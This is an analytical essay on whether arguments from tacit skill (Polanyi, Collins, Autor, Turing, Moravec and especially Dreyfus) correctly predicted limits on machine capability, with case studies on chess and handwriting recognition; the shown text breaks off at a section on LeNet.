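# Which arguments from tacit skill against machine capability failed and which held up

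## What is a tacit skill, and why was it thought to be beyond machines?

A tacit skill is an ability that a person can exercise but cannot fully put into words. Many writers call it tacit knowledge. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do, though hardly any can say how they stay upright. Another is recognising a friend's face in a crowd, which people do at once without being able to explain how.

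Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers, economists and engineers have argued that tacit skills mark a limit to what machines can do. Their examples include reading handwriting, playing Go, driving in traffic, working with the hands and ordinary conversation. The reasoning is intuitively appealing, because somebody has to tell a machine what to do, and people can't give instructions they can't put into words. Whether it is sound depends on what exactly people can't put into words, and on whether the builders of a machine need to know it.

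### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known phrase for it, from a 1966 book, is that "we can know more than we can tell". He had given a fuller account in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he observed that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely mistaken one, of how he keeps his balance. It would be odd to say that the cyclist knows how to cycle but not how to make the movements involved, so he knows how to make them even though he cannot say what they are.

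Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of a thing. A person can attend to it, or can rely on it while attending to something else. A cyclist relies on many small muscular adjustments while attending to the ride. People can describe what they attend to, but they describe what they merely rely on badly or not at all. Trying harder does not help, because people lose their grasp of the whole when they shift their attention to its parts. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times, attending to the sound and the movement of the lips, will find that the word gradually loses its meaning.

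Recognising people works the same way. To build a likeness of a suspect, British police at the time had witnesses pick the closest eyes, lips and chin from a slide file of 550 facial features. Polanyi noted that the composite could serve only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over still pictures of his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

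Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the hidden muscular acts in a skill, and that the results may be useful in training. But he argued that people have the skill without any such study, and that a list of its parts is not enough to pass it on. Instruction always leaves a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort. So medical students have to learn diagnosis at the bedside as well as from the textbook, and zoologists learn to tell species apart only by practising under a teacher.

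People still dispute how much of this knowledge anyone could eventually write down. The economist Michael Piore calls this a puzzle in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*. He had watched factory workers take over new equipment from the engineers who designed it. The workers came to understand the machines differently from the engineers and had great trouble putting that understanding into words.

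### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi classed the cyclist's balance, the doctor's eye and the use of language together as tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks this caused a good deal of confusion, some of it in his own earlier work. Collins came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, the TEA-laser. He described the process as more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says that builders needed contact with people who already had the knowledge.

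Decades later, Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could explain but hasn't, perhaps because she is keeping a secret or hasn't realized that the learner needs to hear it. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this ordinary kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals have it only by taking part in that society. Language is the main example. Cycling in traffic also requires some collective knowledge, because a rider has to know what the other people on the road expect of one another.

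The division matters for machines because Collins thinks science can in principle explain the relational and somatic kinds. The body is a mechanism, and a patient enough investigator could work out how it balances. But he says nobody can explain the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". In a passage reproduced on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), he called it the one real mystery left, because no single speaker decides where a language goes next and each speaker only borrows it from the rest. He also gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still pass depends on what a community accepts. Collins adds that this is not a prophecy, since some genius may explain the social tomorrow.

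On Collins's account, the bodily skills in most of Polanyi's examples are hard for machines but present no deep barrier. Collins points out that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, who always needs contact with somebody who knows. So even if people can learn a trade only by apprenticeship, that does not show whether what written instructions leave out is a bodily skill, a custom of the trade, or merely something nobody has thought to write down.

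### Written rules and learned ones

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor applied Polanyi's remark to computers. To automate a task, he wrote, a programmer must first understand its steps and then write a program that makes the machine follow them. Programmers can do this for payrolls and alphabetical lists. But people break eggs over the edge of a bowl, write persuasive paragraphs and think up hypotheses without knowing the steps, so the programmer can't write them into a program. Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. The idea was already part of the theory of routine tasks that he published with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003.

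The paradox is most serious for programs whose rules are written by hand. Suppose an engineer is writing rules for recognising faces. She has to decide what the program should measure, perhaps the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw, and then state which combinations of measurements belong to which person. The police slide file suggests how hard this is.

She can instead have the program learn from examples. She collects many thousands of photographs, each labelled with the right name, and starts with a formula that contains a very large number of adjustable values, set more or less at random. The program takes in a photograph and puts out a name, which at first is usually wrong. A fixed procedure then works out which way to move each value to make the error slightly smaller, moves it, and goes on to the next photograph. If all goes well, after enough rounds the formula gives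 the right names for new photographs of the same people. The engineer has supplied the examples, a measure of error and a method of correction, but nobody has stated how to recognise a face. Whatever rule the program now follows is spread across the values, where she generally cannot read it, so she can no more say how her program recognises a face than the cyclist can say how he rides.

Autor knew of such systems, and wrote that computer science was trying to get past the paradox with machines that infer from human examples the rules people apply without knowing them. Another economist, Daniel Susskind (2017), argues in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* that this explanation is incomplete, because it still assumes that a machine has to follow the human rules and that learning is a way to uncover them. He argues that a machine may follow rules that don't resemble the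 human ones. He cites a system that drew on 129,450 past cases, more than any doctor could review in a lifetime, to tell whether a patch of discoloured skin was cancerous, and was about as accurate as dermatologists.

Susskind's other main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million possible moves a second. It is the more telling example because its strength came mostly from calculation that engineers had programmed, with little learning. So even a hand-written program can sometimes work without using the expert's own rules. Susskind concludes that people's inability to explain a skill limits a machine only if it has to do the task the way people do.

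### Turing and the argument from informality

Polanyi and the mathematician Alan Turing both spoke at a discussion of mind and machine held by the philosophy department of the University of Manchester on 27 October 1949. Polanyi's prepared statement, which Blum (2010) later edited in *Michael Polanyi*, relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that a formal system of arithmetic contains propositions it can neither prove nor disprove. Polanyi argued that a mathematician can reflect on such a system and go beyond it, and that this act of reflection is outside any formal procedure. In the discussion he said that a mind, unlike a machine, is not fully specifiable. Turing, in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the surviving notes of the meeting, replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find out the program of even quite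 a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

A year later Turing (1950) gave what is probably the first clear statement of the argument, in order to answer it. The paper proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered several objections, including one he called the argument from informality of behaviour. It starts from the impossibility of writing rules for every situation a person may meet. A driver can have a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones, but a fault may make both appear together. It is perhaps safest to stop, but that decision may lead to a further difficulty for which there is no rule either.

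Turing agreed with all of this but denied that anything about machines followed from it. In his reconstruction of the argument, a person who regulated his life by a definite set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so people are not machines. This is a fallacy, because people might be machines that do not run on rules of conduct.

Turing then tried to repair the argument. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, like the one about red lights, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, for example that a man squeaks if somebody pinches him. With laws of behaviour in place of rules of conduct, the logic holds, because something not governed by such laws would not be a machine. But the argument now needs the premise that human behaviour has no complete set of laws. Only observation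 could show this, and no amount of observation would justify ending the search. To demonstrate the problem, Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to study its answers and predict the reply to a number not yet tried. An observer would not have found the program, although it governed the machine throughout.

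The reply is sound, but it establishes only that people could be machines even though they cannot state their rules. It does not establish that anybody can build a machine with human skills, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He proposed that engineers might build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

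### Moravec's paradox

For twenty years after that, researchers progressed fastest in subjects that people find difficult at school. By 1965 computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, describes the result as a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed altogether, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. The gap remained in 1991, when Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, while a robot that could find and move ordinary chessmen would have been complicated and unreliable.

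Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with much that people find easy, such as grasping and walking, while easily doing much that people find hard. Moravec's explanation is that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are efficiently organised for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, which they failed to notice because until recently they had no competition. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

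Autor considers "Polanyi's paradox" the better name because it also explains why the pattern exists. People invented logic and arithmetic for formal problems, so the rules were explicit from the start, whereas sight, balance and common sense evolved without anyone having to spell them out. The two paradoxes have different implications for the future, though. Moravec's paradox concerns which skills are hard for machines, but he did not think any of them would stay out of reach permanently. He thought the gap was largely one of computing power and that hardware would close it in less than fifty years.

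### Seven forms of the argument

People who say that a skill is beyond machines because it is tacit may have quite different reasons in mind. Seven of them recur.

- The no-rules argument: nobody can state the rules of the skill. A machine can follow only rules that somebody has stated. So nobody can program a machine to have the skill.
- The intuition argument: an expert grasps the situation as a whole. A machine calculates over separate pieces, and no amount of calculation amounts to such a grasp. So a machine cannot match the expert.
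- The body argument: the skill depends on having a human-like body and on a life lived in it. A machine has neither. So it cannot have the skill.
- The unusual-cases argument: the skill includes coping with rare situations, of which there is no end. A machine copes only with what its makers prepared it for. So sooner or later it will fail where a person would manage.
- The missing-data argument: the skill depends on signals that nobody records. A machine can learn only from records. So it has nothing to learn the skill from.
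- The membership argument: the skill comes only from belonging to a human society. A machine does not belong to one. So it can at best imitate the skill from outside.
- The teaching argument: written sources leave out part of the skill, and learners get the rest by practising beside somebody who has it. A machine may know everything in the written sources. So people who learn from the machine may still come away without the skill.

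Each of these arguments combines a premise about human skill with a premise about machines. The premises about human skill are mostly plausible, and some are plainly true. The disputes have been about the premises about machines. The no-rules argument is the most vulnerable, because its premise about machines is false of any machine that learns from examples. Anyone who wants to keep its conclusion needs another reason, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave one. Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* recounts his argument that no expert can state the rules of expertise, if there are any, and his separate argument that the skill is so deeply embodied that machine learning will not reach it. The second argument can hold even if the first fails.

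The unusual-cases argument still applies to machines that learn, but in a different form. Turing's broken traffic light, which shows red and green at once, was a problem for people who write rules. A learning system may also fail on it if its examples haven't prepared it for such a case. Polanyi's account of attending to wholes is the natural source for the intuition argument. The membership argument is close to what Collins says about collective knowledge, but it leaves out his reservation about future genius.

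The missing-data argument is about what the records contain and assumes nothing about what machines are. In the case of Fuchs and the photographs, whatever gave Gold away was in the film but not in the stills, so a machine trained only on stills could not have learned it. But people can be wrong about what the records contain. Many think scholarly judgement is safe from machines because it seems to rest on tacit knowledge. Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, extracted the reasoning habits of two humanities scholars from their publications alone and imposed them on a language model, a system trained on text to produce text. Senior academics judged the resulting peer reviews and advice to doctoral students, and every surviving report found them up to the required standard. Two scholars from a single subfield are thin evidence, and the model's lectures drew more reservations. Still,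 more of the skill was in print than people usually assume.

The teaching argument, unlike the other six, is that a pupil may not make progress even if the machine has the knowledge. Testing the machine alone cannot settle this. Settling it requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it.

### How to score a claim

A claim about the limits of machines is worth checking only if it says something definite. Three questions bring that out.

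To judge a claim that machines cannot do something, we need to know what task it named and what standard it set. "Computers cannot recognise faces" might mean that they do worse than a stranger with a photograph, or worse than the person's mother. Later critics sometimes treat such a claim as refuted when a machine has only done an easier task. Defenders are tempted to raise the standard once a machine has reached it, or to complain that the machine used the wrong method. Turing had met that complaint by 1950, when he wrote that if one describes how a machine might do something, people find the method rather base. The complaint counts only if the original claim was about method.

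Writers often leave unclear whether they mean that the methods of their day cannot do a task or that no machine ever could, and readers fill in the answer themselves. Autor wrote that many familiar tasks "cannot currently be computerized". Piore reads the same paper as holding that machines would never be a complete substitute for the human capacity to generate tacit knowledge. Autor's statement could be true in 2014 and false in 2016 without Autor having been wrong. The claim Piore describes covers all machines at all times, so a single success of the right kind would refute it.

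Most claims that machines cannot do a task give no date, so they can be refuted, but the passing of time can never confirm them. A forecast that no machine will do a given task within twenty years can turn out to be plainly right.

This report sorts claims into three outcomes. A claim has failed if a machine has met the standard the claim set. It was right only about the method if it was true of the machines and techniques of its day but false of machines in general. It has held so far if no machine has yet met the standard, though a later one could still do so. Many authors argued from the limits of a technique to the limits of machines. It is fairest to score those two claims separately, since an author can be right about the technique and wrong about what would come after it.

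### A bird in a fleeting glimpse

Autor's list of tacit tasks also includes identifying a species of bird from a fleeting glimpse, which is similar to Polanyi's example of the zoologist. Susskind reports that Autor used the bird example again in 2015 as a task that computers could not readily take over, and that an app that did it came out later that year. Susskind cites this as one of several cases in which economists judged a task to be beyond machines shortly before a machine performed it.

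The case is less clear-cut than that when checked against the three questions. The task, naming the species, is definite enough. The standard is only partly defined, because Autor said how little the observer gets to see, but not how often the answer has to be right or whether the machine is being compared with a beginner or a lifelong birdwatcher. On scope, the 2014 paper said "currently" and gave as the reason that "we don't know 'the rules'", but it set no date.

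Susskind's footnote cites the photo-identification page of Merlin, a birdwatching app. A photograph offers much more than a glimpse. The image stays still, and the photographer has already found and framed the bird, which is part of what makes birdwatching hard. Susskind also gives no figure for how often the app was right. On a strict reading, then, the app did not meet the standard Autor described, and "failed" is too harsh a verdict on his argument.

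The verdict "right about the method only" fits the birdwatching argument better. Nobody has written down how birdwatchers identify a bird from a glimpse, but photo-identification software doesn't need such an account because it learns from labelled pictures. Identifying a bird from a glimpse and identifying one from a photograph differ largely in equipment, since a fast shutter can turn many glimpses into photographs. The release of a photo app in 2015 did not show whether machines could identify birds that are too quick or too far away for a usable picture.

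## Was Dreyfus right that computers could not have human expertise?

Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known defender of the view that computers could not have human expertise. He was right that the AI of the 1960s, in which people wrote a program's rules by hand, would not produce much of what people do with ease. But he was wrong to say that real progress would require a completely different kind of machine.

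In the mid-1960s Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research (Brey, 2001). His very hostile report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), likened the field to the alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what seemed to be dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to show simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns.

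### What the programs lacked

Across the field, Dreyfus saw early success on easy cases followed by unexpected difficulties. He thought this happened because programs lacked three of the ways people handle information.

One ability Dreyfus thought computers lacked was what he called fringe consciousness, and his main example was chess. A player thinking aloud for Newell and Simon remarked that an opposing rook had no defender before he started working through moves and replies, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Newell and his colleagues believed that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus, citing Polanyi, concluded that cues from all over the board had drawn his attention to the rook without his considering any of them separately. A program could only count out,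 and the number of positions to count grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead.

People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a program that planned proofs in logic by ignoring inessential steps. But the programmers themselves had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

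The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a machine with all the facts needed to understand such sentences. Dreyfus added that "stand near me" may mean touching distance when said to a child in a crowd, and a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. People make the meaning only as precise as the occasion requires, but a computer, he thought, needs everything to be definite from the start. Recognising a face takes all three abilities.

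He then sorted tasks by how well he expected computers to do them. He expected them to do well at checkers, simple logic and reading a typed page. He expected only limited success at chess and Go, which have exact rules but too many possibilities. He listed no workable kind of program for translation or for recognizing varied or distorted patterns. Few critics of AI have made such specific predictions, which makes his easier to check.

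### Four assumptions

Seven years later, Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why researchers stayed optimistic when their results kept disappointing them. He attributed four assumptions to them:

- The biological assumption is that the brain, at some level, works by separate on-off operations, as a digital computer does.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
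- The epistemological assumption is that, whether or not people follow rules, someone can describe any orderly human behaviour in formal rules and use them to reproduce it.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without its context.

The biological and psychological assumptions are about people. Even if both were false, a machine might still do everything people do, by other means. So the case against machines depends on the other two assumptions, especially the epistemological one. Turing had made a similar point when he distinguished the rules a person follows from the laws that govern a person's behaviour.

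### How experts leave the rules behind

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus gave a fuller account of human skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They divided learning into five stages, using driving as one example. A novice follows rules regardless of the situation, such as changing gear at a given speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues he has met in practice and can't easily define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver has too many rules and cues to attend to, so he chooses a goal and focuses on the ones that matter for it.

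At the fourth stage, proficiency, the driver recognizes what kind of situation he is in without working it out. Coming to a bend in the rain, he feels that he is going too fast, and then decides what to do. The expert eases off the pedal without deliberating. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote two years later, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, that in place of rules the expert has knowledge of what to do in a vast number of special cases.

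If this is right, an engineer who interviews experts to write down their rules will get a beginner's rules, which the experts no longer use. The brothers expected programs built this way to reach competence at best. The five stages persuasively explain why experts can't describe how they work, though real learners are surely less orderly. They are a narrower argument about machines, because they count against copying the expert's rules but not against a program that starts from the special cases.

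### What Dreyfus predicted about chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, and he mocked Simon's forecast that a computer would be world champion by 1967. That year Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped run MIT's AI laboratory, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt. Mac Hack won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) records that Dreyfus replied indignantly that the sentence had been a statement of fact, not a prediction.

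As worded, Dreyfus's claim was right. It is in the present tense, so a program that appeared later can't make it false. The story that he said no computer would ever beat him at chess, and then lost to one, is an inaccurate account of the paper.

But the paper does contain predictions. In its summary, Dreyfus put chess among the activities in which significant developments "must await computers of an entirely different sort". His reason was that a program has to identify which pieces are in danger to judge a position, but danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger. He argued that if the programmers refined their definitions far enough, the program would go round in a circle, and its limits would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He granted that a machine could in theory calculate the whole game.

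Dreyfus kept this view after Mac Hack beat him. In 1972 he acknowledged the loss, calling himself a rank amateur, but argued that the program had reached "a point of saturation". It had lost every tournament game for two years, which he said was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers.

Dreyfus's forecast about chess failed. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat Kasparov mainly by counting out, or searching through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus thought this method had almost reached its limit, so he was wrong about the method as well as the result. His description of how people play may still be correct, but a computer did not need to play that way to win.

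### Papert's reply

Papert's memo is angry and much of it is abuse, but its central objection is serious. Papert said that when Dreyfus could not see how one particular procedure would do a task, he concluded that no procedure could. His arguments therefore applied only to the crudest programs. For instance, he wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the items one by one.

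Dreyfus made the same mistake about games. He attributed the good play of Arthur Samuel's checkers program to checkers being simple enough to calculate, unlike chess. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. The difference is large, but it is only one of degree, and how much it matters depends on the size of the computer. Human checkers players also seem to take in the board as a whole, yet a simple procedure had matched them. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'", and asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

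Dreyfus wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer methods would push back the boundary of what computers could do. There he said only that the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that it "is near", and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. Between the two passages he presented no new experiments, only an argument that the boundary exists as a matter of principle. Even if that argument were sound, it would not show where the boundary lies.

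### Where the inference breaks

Dreyfus's version of the no-rules argument comes down to four steps:

1. Experts do not work by following rules, and they cannot state rules that would reproduce their skill.
2. So programmers cannot get the skill from experts as a set of rules.
3. A digital computer does only what explicit instructions tell it to do.
4. So a digital computer cannot have the skill.

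The first two steps are plausible, and the third is true. The fourth does not follow, because the instructions in step 3 need not be the rules in steps 1 and 2. Deep Blue followed explicit instructions that no grandmaster uses. In a program that learns to recognise faces, the explicit instructions are all arithmetic and don't mention faces. Facts about an expert's knowledge can show that the skill doesn't come from these rules, but ruling out a machine would require showing that the arithmetic can't produce it.

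Dreyfus wrote that the brain is a physical thing, so in principle someone could write down the equations that govern it and solve them on a digital computer. That computer would process facts about chemistry rather than facts about chess, but it would get the brain's results. He also conceded that nothing he had said so far ruled out computers processing "in their own way" the information that people process. He stopped short of concluding that computers could have human expertise because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Both obstacles were real in 1965, but neither is a limit on what machines can do. A machine that learns from examples avoids them because its builders don't need equations for the brain.

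Dreyfus had considered learning and dismissed it. Bar-Hillel thought that only a program capable of sophisticated learning would ever translate well. Dreyfus answered that learning a language already requires the human ways of handling information, so an appeal to learning could not solve the problem. But this assumes that there is no other way to learn, which is the point in dispute. His evidence was also thin. The only language-learning program he discussed at any length memorised pairs of nonsense syllables. His bibliography has nothing by Frank Rosenblatt, who in the late 1950s had built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections.

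The argument from principle in the last part of the paper has a different fault. Dreyfus imagined a machine betting on horses. Almost anything might matter, including whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that examined every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that the same is true of any person who isn't superhumanly well informed. This unusual-cases argument shows that the machine will sometimes lose to somebody, but to prove that it lacks human skill, Dreyfus needed to show that it would lose more often than people do.

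### Neural networks and the scoring of Dreyfus

By the late 1980s neural networks, the descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptron, were back in favour. In their 1988 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus took the revival partly as a vindication. They argued that the older approach was failing because it relied on the assumption that every domain has a theory, a set of basic elements and principles from which intelligent behaviour follows. Neural networks did not rely on that assumption. If they succeeded, their success might show that people also get along in the world without a theory of it.

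The article also describes how the perceptron fell out of favour. In a 1969 book, Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky proved that single-layer networks cannot compute certain functions. They added their "intuitive judgment" that networks with more layers would be no better, and most of the field believed them. A year earlier, Papert had accused Dreyfus of a very similar error, condemning all procedures because one had failed.

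But the brothers did not expect much from networks either, and wrote that networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Their main worry was generalisation. A network has to generalise from its examples to new cases of the same type, but any set of examples fits many types, just as a number series in an intelligence test has more than one possible continuation. Most people share a sense of which continuation is reasonable. A designer can restrict a network to generalisations that seem sensible, but the network then depends on the designer's judgment, which won't carry over to a new context. They suggested that a network may require human needs, emotions and a humanlike body that can be hurt if it is to share the human sense of what is reasonable.

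Dreyfus kept up this criticism of learning systems in the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. According to Schuering and Schmid's *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), he objected there that such systems predict and imitate without genuine understanding.

Neural networks run on digital computers, so whether their success refutes Dreyfus depends on what he claimed. If he meant that hand-written rules would never capture everyday skill, it supports him, though only about the method; if he meant that digital computers never would, it refutes him. His 1965 wording leaves little doubt that he meant digital computers, the kind of machine that later succeeded. He said that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and put his long-term hope in "non-digital automata". He did not rule out every possible machine, since in 1972 he saw no reason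 in principle why people could not build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like human ones.

The brothers' suggestion about needs and bodies is a separate claim, a version of the body argument. They qualified it with "perhaps", and neither chess nor the failure of hand-written rules bears on it.

### Later verdicts

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, treat the 1965 paper as a forecast and are impressed. They class Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, who nevertheless foresaw that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. They judge that he was often right and "right for the right reasons". His mistake, they think, was to push his claims to extremes, and he failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods. They point to programs that beat everyone at chess,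 translate passably and win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

In the discussion below the study, one comment goes further, calling Dreyfus "the most correct predictor for AI around" in 1965. Another commenter objects that someone who answers "never" to every question about AI will be right for as long as progress is slow, and that nobody can learn anything from him. That objection is fair to some of Dreyfus's later pessimism but not to the 1965 paper, in which he expected computers to succeed at some tasks and fail at others and gave a reason for the difference. For the next two decades, his account was a better guide than what the enthusiasts offered. It was a worse guide after that, because his reason applied to one way of programming and he had extended it to computers in general.

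Schuering and Schmid conclude that AI has still not completely disproved Dreyfus. They argue that a self-driving car that hits a pole to spare a person may appear to reason ethically, but is only carrying out what people have built into it. Their examples, which include Siri booking a flight, are out of date, but the larger problem is that they have changed the standard. Dreyfus asked in 1965 what behaviour a computer could exhibit, and by that standard it doesn't matter whether the machine really understands. They also describe his statements as very open-ended, which would help explain why nobody has refuted them.

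In *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), the philosopher Charles Lowney asks whether self-driving cars show that Dreyfus and Collins were wrong, and answers "Not really". He thinks they were right that something about skill resists explanation, but wrong to treat it as belonging only to humans, which forced them to retreat every time a machine learned something new. Lowney attributes it to the structure of skill, whether a human or a machine has the skill. He compares neural networks with Polanyi's account of how people rely on clues while attending to the whole. A network's many inputs combine through hidden layers into one output, and nobody can say what each part contributed. A machine that learns a skill this way has not reduced it to rules.

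Lowney says Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive, but the footnote where the source should be is blank. In 1972 Dreyfus did mention crossing a busy street, but only as something nobody expected of the robots anticipated at the time.

The comparison with networks is useful because it explains how Dreyfus could be right that skill is more than a list of rules and still be wrong about computers. His argument against computers needed a difference between people and digital machines, but Lowney found a similarity. If a network can be as hard to put into words as a cyclist's balance, then that difficulty doesn't prevent a machine from having a skill. Lowney's thesis is consistent with machines either learning to drive or failing to, so it doesn't help predict which skills they will fail to acquire.

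## Was reading handwriting beyond machines?

In 1965 Dreyfus could not name a workable kind of program for recognising varied or distorted patterns, of which handwriting is the most familiar example. Nearly forty years later, three economists still gave reading handwriting as an example of a task that nobody could program a computer to do, although banks and post offices were by then using machines that read a good deal of it.

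### Routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why employers who bought computers also hired more educated workers. They traced the computer's ability to carry out stored, fully specified instructions back to the Jacquard loom of 1801. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in bookkeeping or monitoring the temperature of a steel line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them in code. As computing gets cheaper, employers replace people with computers in routine tasks. In nonroutine tasks that involve solving problems or dealing with people, computers make workers more productive, and demand for those workers grows.

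The theory fit American data for 1960 to 1998 well. From the 1970s on, work shifted away from routine tasks, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* estimated that its model could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates. The paper has more than 3,400 citations in the EconPapers index.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) classed "deciphering the scrawled handwriting on a personal check", along with driving through city traffic, as easy for most adults but not routine, because it takes abilities that "cannot at present be described in terms of a set of programmable rules".

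Taken literally, this version of the no-rules argument means only that nobody in 2003 could write the rules down. It implies a limit on machines only if computers need such rules, and the paper did state that this need appeared to be a binding constraint "at present". A footnote mentioned neural networks, but as software under development that had played little part in the computer revolution so far. That was probably fair for the economy as a whole up to 1998, but it was wrong about handwriting.

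### Machines in the post office and the bank

In 1997 the US Postal Service employed 32,000 people at 55 centres to type in the addresses that its machines could not read. They keyed 19 billion letters that year, according to Govindaraju (2016), in *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter*, a presentation on the software that the University at Buffalo developed to read such addresses. The software worked largely by comparing each handwritten word with a list of possible words, which is far easier than reading a word that could be anything. Govindaraju dates its first use to 1996, but Saldarini (1999), in *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system*, puts the launch just before Christmas 1997.

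Postal sorting machines handled 2 percent of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53 percent two years later, as Mayer (1999) reported in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. They still could not read bad handwriting, and sometimes could not find the address on the envelope. By 2014 they were sorting 98 percent of handwritten letters without help, and only one keying centre was left, with 1,600 staff.

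Autor, Levy and Murnane knew that machines could read handwritten checks because they had studied a bank that used them to do it. Their 2002 paper, *Upstairs, Downstairs*, describes a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank, that processed 2.8 million checks a day. In 1994 the bank began photographing the checks and using software to read the amount in figures, whether printed or handwritten. By 1999 the software was reading about 57 percent of the checks. The others went to a fast typist, who saw the figures on a screen. If the typist was unsure, a slower colleague looked at the whole check and compared the figures with the amount in words.

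The authors classed reading clear handwriting as a rules-based task, which the computer had taken over, and deciphering poor handwriting as nonroutine. That is presumably why the 2003 paper uses the word "scrawled". But the boundary between the two tasks was just the limit of what the software could read, and that limit was moving. The authors noted that the software was improving and that the bank needed fewer typists per million checks. They give no sign that anybody had found the rules for reading clear handwriting. If a task counts as routine once a machine does it, the theory can't be refuted, but it also can't predict what machines will do next.

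### How LeNet learns to read a digit

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported that many commercial text readers of the time used neural networks. They agreed with the economists about the difficulty of programming the skill by hand, writing that handwriting varies so much that it is "almost impossible to build an accurate recognition system entirely by hand". They concluded that recognition systems should rely more on machine learning.

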